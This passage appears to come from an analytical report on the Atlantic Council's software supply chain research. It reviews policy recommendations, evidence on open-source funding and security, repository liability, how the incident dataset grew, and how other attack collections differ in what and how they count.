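The 2023 report, which Herr and Scott co-wrote, treats open-source software as infrastructure and compares it with three other systems. Water users must check that their supply is fit for its purpose, and the largest users bear the most responsibility for sustaining it. Capital markets can hide a dangerous dependence on a few assets. Roads and bridges need routine maintenance, but they often get funding only after a collapse.

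Scott and colleagues made seven recommendations, three of them about responsible use. They recommended that federal agencies have offices to manage their open-source strategy, that NIST write a framework for using open-source code responsibly, and that experienced companies and nonprofits set a standard for contributing to projects. They also proposed a CISA office to identify critical packages, which builds on the 2020 proposal for a dependency map.

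The other three recommendations called for resources on a larger scale than in 2020. A CISA fund for urgent needs would be worth millions or tens of millions of dollars. A separate trust would grow to hundreds of millions, funded by congressional appropriations and a small share of corporate taxes. Companies could also "adopt" packages they depended on. Most of the money would go through software foundations and other intermediaries, because governments rarely know individual projects well enough to fund them directly.

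The authors also ran a survey in which 65 percent of respondents thought government had a necessary role in the long-term health of open-source software, and 70 percent considered direct public funding necessary. Only 46 of the more than 2,000 people the survey could have reached replied, so the percentages are weak evidence of what developers want.

### Does funding make open-source projects more secure?

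Both reports assumed that funding open source projects improves their security. The 2024 DFRLab study tested this assumption on the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two repositories, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The researchers used the program funder-finder to look for six kinds of funding, including GitHub sponsorship, the fundraising platform Open Collective, and Tidelift, a company that passes money from businesses to maintainers. They rated each project's security practices from 0 to 10 with another program, Scorecard, which checks, for example, whether a project signs its releases and fixes known vulnerabilities.

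In PyPI, every kind of funding was associated with a higher average score. The difference was about a point or more for Tidelift, Open Collective and GitHub sponsorship of organisations. In npm, only Open Collective and sponsorship of organisations were associated with higher overall scores. The researchers concluded that sponsoring individual developers had no apparent effect. Projects with several funders tended to score higher, although in npm this was true only of those with three or more.

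One result counts against the case for funding, because funded npm projects were less likely to use branch protection, which restricts changes to the main copy of the code. Branch protection can limit what an intruder does with a stolen developer account, a common way into open-source packages.

The study refers to "prima facie evidence of a positive effect", but it compared projects at a single point in time, and well-run projects may attract more sponsors. To suggest that funding comes first, the researchers cite Tidelift's own study, in which 26 projects raised their scores over 20 months while other projects' scores stayed level or fell. Tidelift had a commercial interest in the result and had offered those maintainers incentives to improve their scores, so its study is weak evidence for the effect of unrestricted money.

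Some of the association is nearly automatic because Tidelift requires projects to have a security policy, and Scorecard gives credit for a file named SECURITY.md. A high score also doesn't prove that a project is safe. An audit could find and fix a serious flaw without changing the score, and a high score doesn't prevent typosquatting.

The study offers only modest support for spending $25 million through CISA. It recorded whether projects had each kind of funding but not how much, so it cannot show what effect a larger budget would have. CISA's grants would also pay specifically for security, and the researchers thought the case for that was already stronger, pointing to a Department of Homeland Security project that worked on hardening open-source code from 2006 to 2009. A grant programme could produce better evidence by choosing at random among eligible applicants and comparing the results,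 a method the researchers favour but consider difficult and expensive.

### Liability for repositories and app stores

The 2020 report also proposed that Congress let victims sue the operators of large open-source repositories, app stores and registries of containers (software packaged with what it needs to run). A victim could claim damages if an attack resulted from code that did not meet baseline practices based on the Overlay. Operators would have to enforce those practices and help developers sign their code, distribute it and alert users to updates. The proposal set a cap of $100,000 per instance but did not specify the minimum size of a covered operator. It called for the law to cover at least GitHub, Bitbucket, GitLab and SourceForge, plus the organisations behind several container systems.

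The main argument for liability is that a few repository operators can change the behaviour of a vast number of projects. A volunteer may not have the time or money to set up secure signing, but a large repository can provide it to everyone. Victims also have little recourse, because most open-source code is licensed "as is" and users usually have no contract with its developers.

A repository, however, has much less control over a product than the companies for which the report's legal model was designed. Breaking Trust borrowed that model, "final goods assembler" liability, from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to advise on cyber strategy. An assembler chooses components and puts them into a finished product, whereas a repository mostly hosts other people's code, often for free. Repository operators worried about lawsuits might remove small projects whose volunteers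 could not document their practices.

Scott and colleagues argue instead that a package's largest beneficiaries should do most to support it, because a package becomes critical through how others use it. By this reasoning, a bank that builds its payment system on a volunteer's package is responsible for checking and maintaining the code. Their seven recommendations do not include liability for repositories, and none of the federal measures above introduced it.

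The cap also needs a definition of "instance". The 2020 campaign of lookalike Ruby packages involved more than 700 packages and 100,000 downloads. If the whole campaign were one instance, the maximum would be $100,000, too little to worry a large company. Counting each package would raise it to $70 million. Counting each download would raise it to $10 billion, enough to close almost any repository.

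Liability would also not cover some malicious apps that attackers wrote and signed themselves, since these might meet the baseline practices. The case for liability is stronger for commercial app stores, which already screen apps and earn money from them, than for free repositories run by nonprofits.

### Allies, cryptography and disclosure

The third cluster of recommendations begins with learning more about attackers. Breaking Trust asks the Director of National Intelligence to commission a study of links between states and criminal groups in major supply chain attacks, and to publish a limited version within six months of the study's completion. It also calls for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA, the NSA and the US Justice Department to lead a wider group of allies that would share information, investigate attacks and agree on how to attribute them to states. The report names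 Britain, Japan, Australia, the Netherlands, Poland and Estonia as partners.

Joint attribution could make an accusation harder to dismiss, but it requires governments to share evidence that may expose their intelligence sources. Organisations from four of those six countries worked with CISA, the NSA and the FBI on the 2026 SBOM document. This shows that these countries can cooperate on technical guidance, but that is politically much easier than jointly accusing China or Russia of an attack.

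Herr and colleagues also urged governments to support strong cryptography, which code signing depends on, and to stop encouraging weak or compromised standards. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order with deadlines for encryption that quantum computers could not break (Kelley, 2026, *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use*). OMB then issued instructions for a phased migration, which require each agency to submit a plan (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). The migration matters for software supply chains because a powerful enough quantum computer could work out many of today's private signing keys from the matching public keys. It would not address Herr and colleagues' concern that a government might promote a weak standard or ask for a backdoor.

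Breaking Trust's last recommendation is that the NSA and its British counterpart disclose more of the flaws they discover in code signing and firmware protections. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep such flaws secret to use them for spying. Breaking Trust accepts that disclosure involves a trade-off, but argues that a flaw useful mainly for impersonating legitimate software should usually be reported to the vendor, because someone else may steal or rediscover it. In January 2020, six months before the report, the NSA announced that it had found one such flaw, a critical one in a Windows 10 cryptographic library, and had reported it to Microsoft. According to the Atlantic Council's project page, Loomis and Scott used the case in a Lawfare article on how disclosure decisions could help secure software supply chains.

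## How the dataset grew and how researchers have used it

The Atlantic Council kept adding incidents to the dataset until September 2023, more than three years after the report. Loomis and colleagues list three versions on the dataset's page. The Atlantic Council's slides for the 2021 Enigma security conference include a count from the period between the first two versions.

| Date | Version | Entries | Attacks | Disclosures |
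|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | First version, published with the report | 115 | 82 | 33 |
| 2021 | Enigma slides | 139 | 103 | 36 |
| 2021 | Second version | 161 | 117 | 44 |
| September 2023 | Third version | 250 | 168 | 82 |

An earlier edition of the page, also by Loomis and colleagues, gives 72 disclosures for 2023. That is probably a mistake, because 168 and 72 add up to only 240. The Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust*, from March 2021, includes 138 incidents, while the Enigma slides include 139, perhaps because the team merged or removed an entry.

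The dataset gained 89 entries between its second and third versions, 38 of them disclosures. The total rose by 55 percent and attacks by 44 percent, while disclosures nearly doubled. Disclosures may have risen only because researchers were looking harder for flaws after SolarWinds.

The 51 additional attacks did not necessarily take place between 2021 and 2023. The Enigma slides cover 2010 to 2020, the same years as the first version, yet they have 24 more entries. Some of these, such as the SolarWinds attack, came to light after July 2020, and others may be older cases that the first search missed. The date of an incident is therefore a better basis for measuring trends than the version of the dataset in which it first appeared.

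The dataset's total is also easy to get wrong. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council's project page still gave it as 161 entries. The earlier edition of the dataset page gives the same number for the 2020 report, which analysed 115.

### What the Council drew from later versions

The first version attributed 27 attacks to states. The Enigma slides raised this to at least 30, and the Atlantic Council's slides of October 2021 raised it to at least 32. However, the share of all attacks attributed to states fell from 33 percent to 29 and then 27 percent. This is weak evidence that other attackers were becoming more active, because analysts often need months or years to attribute an attack, so the newest cases are the most likely to lack a named culprit.

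Handler (2022), in *The 5×5—Reflections on trusting trust*, reports that open-source software featured in at least 42 attacks or disclosures between 2010 and 2021. The first version of the dataset had 25 entries with the open-source label. If Handler counted the same label in the 161-entry version, the share rose from 22 to 26 percent. However, Handler's wording covers "projects and repositories", so the count may include entries that the codebook classifies differently.

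The Council published a set of expert comments for the 2023 update. In the Atlantic Council's *Kink in the chain* (2023), Sara Ann Brackett, who worked on the dataset, wrote that most of the open-source attacks in it relied on malicious packages posing as legitimate ones. Some attackers made their packages more convincing through StarJacking. A package's page can display the popularity figures of a project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and some package repositories did not check that the package and the project belonged together. An attacker could link a new malicious package to a famous project to make the package look just as popular.

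Other cases involved web domains and storage addresses that maintainers had let lapse. Researchers found that thousands of npm maintainers had email addresses at expired domains, so anyone who bought one of these domains could have reset the maintainer's password and taken over the account. In another case, a widely used package downloaded an add-on from an abandoned storage address, and an attacker claimed the address and put malware there.

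William Loomis pointed to two newer methods. In dependency confusion, an attacker learns the name of a package that a company uses internally and publishes a malicious one under the same name in a public repository. Many installation tools look in the public repository first and fetch the wrong package. In the other method, attackers use one supply chain attack to set up another. In 2023, attackers got into 3CX, which makes software for business phone calls, through a tampered copy of a financial program called X_Trader, and then tampered with 3CX's own desktop app. Someone adding this case to a dataset could reasonably record it as one incident or two.

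### *Broken Trust* and the Sunburst campaign

*Broken Trust*, the Council's most detailed use of its own data, compares the Sunburst espionage campaign with seven earlier attacks. The security firm FireEye disclosed the first known part of the campaign in December 2020. Intruders had broken into SolarWinds and inserted malware into updates for its Orion program. About 18,000 customers received the updates. The intruders then exploited just over a hundred organisations, including nine US government agencies. As many as 30 percent of these break-ins did not involve SolarWinds software.

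The seven earlier attacks include CCleaner, Kingslayer and Flame. The other four involved Able Desktop, a Mongolian chat program; VeraPort, a South Korean tool for installing security software; a Vietnamese certificate authority, in an operation called SignSight; and the network equipment maker Juniper. According to the Atlantic Council's summary of the report, the attackers in each case entered sensitive networks quietly and stayed for months or years. Many targeted administrative and security tools, which have wide permissions on the networks where they run.

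These cases show that Sunburst had precedents, but not how common such attacks are, because the Council chose them for their resemblance to Sunburst and they made up less than a quarter of the state attacks then in the dataset.

According to the Council, Sunburst differed from earlier attacks in what the intruders did after they got in. They abused Microsoft's identity software, which controls who can log in and what each user can open, to grant themselves permissions. They used these permissions to move from the victims' own networks into Office 365, Microsoft's cloud service, and take emails and files. The dataset has no obvious place for this step because its depth scale, which runs from applications to physical systems, has no level for cloud accounts. An entry for Sunburst could therefore include the hijacked update and the stolen data, but not the feature the Council considered most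 important.

*Broken Trust* makes twelve recommendations, which give more attention to cloud services than the 2020 report did. The October 2021 slides show that the Overlay was still among them. Including it is somewhat at odds with the report's warning against adding "vague new secure development standards" to a system that already had too many unmet controls, although the Overlay was meant more to organise existing controls than to add new ones.

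### What the dataset lacks after September 2023

The dataset does not seem to have been updated since September 2023. In July 2026 its page still listed that version as the latest, although the project page described the work as ongoing. The Council continued to follow the subject in other ways. In *The 5x5—The XZ backdoor*, Messieh (2024) collected experts' views on one of the most serious open-source attacks to date, which came to light six months after the September 2023 update.

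XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone pressured its maintainer over a long period to share control of the project, eventually gained that control, and added a backdoor. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* classifies the root cause of the compromise as "control handoff". It adds that outsiders could not rebuild the released files exactly from the public source code, which made tampering harder to notice.

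The survey sorts incidents by how the attacker first got in. Willison (2025) summarises some of the results: five cases of phishing, about five of stolen long-lived credentials, three handoffs where the maintainer willingly gave the attacker access, and four that began with GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on a project's code. The Council's codebook would probably put the first three categories under account access. That would hide a practical difference, because phishing-resistant logins don't prevent handoffs.

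The attack on axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests, took place in March 2026. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, a guide from Google's threat intelligence group, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) report that attackers tricked a maintainer, took over the account, and published versions of axios that depended on a malicious package, which installed a backdoor. The npm repository removed the altered versions within three hours, but axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million every three hours on average. Many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions, but Google still helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

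Google attributes the axios attack to North Korea, along with the 3CX attack and a 2025 theft of about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency. In that theft, the attackers tampered with software that the victim used to approve transactions. The first version of the dataset has only one North Korean attack, from 2013, so a reader who relied on the 2020 report to understand state attackers would now greatly underestimate North Korea's role.

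Attacks on conventional software have also continued. From June to December 2025, intruders compromised the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++. In early 2026, others tampered with the installers of DAEMON Tools, a disk-image program. Most victims of the DAEMON Tools attack, like most victims of the CCleaner attack, received only the first stage of the malware. Vanderlee and Carrera say that such attacks "remain rare" and that most of the largest recent incidents involved open-source code and developer tools.

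### Who has used the report and the data

Academic researchers have mostly cited the report as background. Ladisa, Plate and colleagues built a tree of 107 ways to insert malicious code into open-source projects and linked it to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022). They cite the report for the general points that attackers exploit trust between the people involved in open source and use typosquatting, and that SBOMs are a safeguard. Their main sources of incidents include collections from IQT Labs and Backstabber's Knife Collection, but not the Council's dataset. Several cases, including XcodeGhost, ShadowHammer and strong_password, appear in both works because both drew on public reporting.

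The blog post *Atlantic Council Report On Software Supply Chains* (2020) relayed Schneier's recommendation of Breaking Trust within weeks of the report's publication. IQT Labs, part of an organisation that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, includes the report in a short reading list alongside its own data, *software-supply-chain-compromises* (2020).

Outside analysis of the Council's data seems to be rare. The findings in circulation, such as the number of state attacks or open-source incidents, come from the Council itself. Researchers who needed incidents to analyse have gone elsewhere. In the clearest example, *SoK* (2024), Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues used 183 incidents from IQT Labs. They chose that list because it records the point of compromise, covers several classes of attack, whereas some other collections hold only malware samples, and had been used in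 earlier research. They do not discuss the Council's dataset, which also covers many kinds of attack and has a field for how the attacker got in.

Convenience may have played a part, since IQT Labs published its list as a plain data file on GitHub, put it in the public domain, and invited corrections. But the list is no more current than the Council's. IQT Labs last changed it in September 2022 and has since archived it, so it also lacks the XZ and axios attacks.

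In an outside analysis, Abu Ishgair and colleagues sorted the incidents by what the attacker compromised: people and their credentials, code and other products, tools and services, or steps in the production process. Attackers compromised code and other products in 82 percent of incidents and tools and services in 26 percent; an incident could count in more than one group. They then compared the attacks with the available defences and found that nearly 25 percent of the effort in industry tools went to recording how each production step was carried out, although fewer than 1 percent of the attacks involved the weakness that such records address.

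The mismatch may reflect misplaced effort, but Abu Ishgair and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from a single incident could explain it. The Council's dataset would help test that explanation because it has fields for impact, depth and the downstream target.

### Why other collections have such different totals

Each collection counts something different, and the totals range from fewer than 200 to tens of thousands.

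| Collection | What it counts | Size | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Publicly reported attacks and disclosures | 250, from 2010 to 2023 | Which methods and targets did states and other attackers choose? |
| IQT Labs | Publicly reported compromises | 183 in the version Abu Ishgair and colleagues used | Which part of the supply chain did attackers compromise? |
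| Backstabber's Knife Collection | Malicious open-source packages | 174, from 2015 to 2019 | How does the malicious code work and avoid detection? |
| Sonatype | Mainly malicious open-source packages | 88,000 in its 2022 report | How much malicious material must repositories and their users filter out? |

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) is a manual study of code from packages used in real attacks. Ladisa and colleagues note that typosquatting was the most common attack method in the study, followed by taking over a maintainer's account. That agrees with Brackett's comment on the Council's dataset, and the agreement is reassuring because the two teams collected different things.

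*An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023) cites counts of supply chain attacks from Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components: 216 from February 2015 to June 2019, 929 from July 2019 to May 2020, more than 12,000 in 2020 and 2021, and 88,000 in the 2022 report. Some of these figures cover separate periods of unequal length, whereas the Council's totals accumulate from 2010, so a ratio between them would be meaningless even if both counted the same events.

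The size of a dataset depends heavily on whether it counts incidents or packages. The campaign of lookalike Ruby packages in February 2020 can be a single entry in a dataset of incidents, but it would add more than 700 entries to a collection of packages, about four times as many as Backstabber's Knife Collection contains. If Sonatype counted each package as an attack, this campaign would make up about three quarters of its 929 attacks for the period. SolarWinds adds one entry to a dataset of incidents but none to a collection of open-source packages, because Orion is a commercial product.

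Package counts can also rise quickly without a similar rise in the number of attackers or victims. Henrik Plate, one of the researchers behind the taxonomy, explained in *Kink in the chain* that automation lets attackers publish each extra package with almost no effort, so a campaign can be worthwhile even if very few people install one. In May 2023, Python's repository had to suspend new package registrations because of such campaigns. Better scanning also raises the counts, since a repository that checks every upload will find packages that nobody would have reported as an incident.

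CNCF TAG Security, a group that works on the security of cloud software, gathers examples of different kinds of attack in its *Catalog of Supply Chain Compromises* so that developers can learn from them. The catalog avoids the problem by not trying to list or count every case. It is a good place to look for precedents, but the number of examples of each kind doesn't show how often that kind occurs.

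The same caution applies to recent growth. Vanderlee and Carrera cite figures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, in which the number of malicious packages rose by 1,444 percent from 2024 to 2025. Over the same period, they found only a handful of attacks on conventional software. An updated version of the Council's dataset could include both kinds of attack, but it would show a much smaller increase if it counted each campaign once rather than counting every package.
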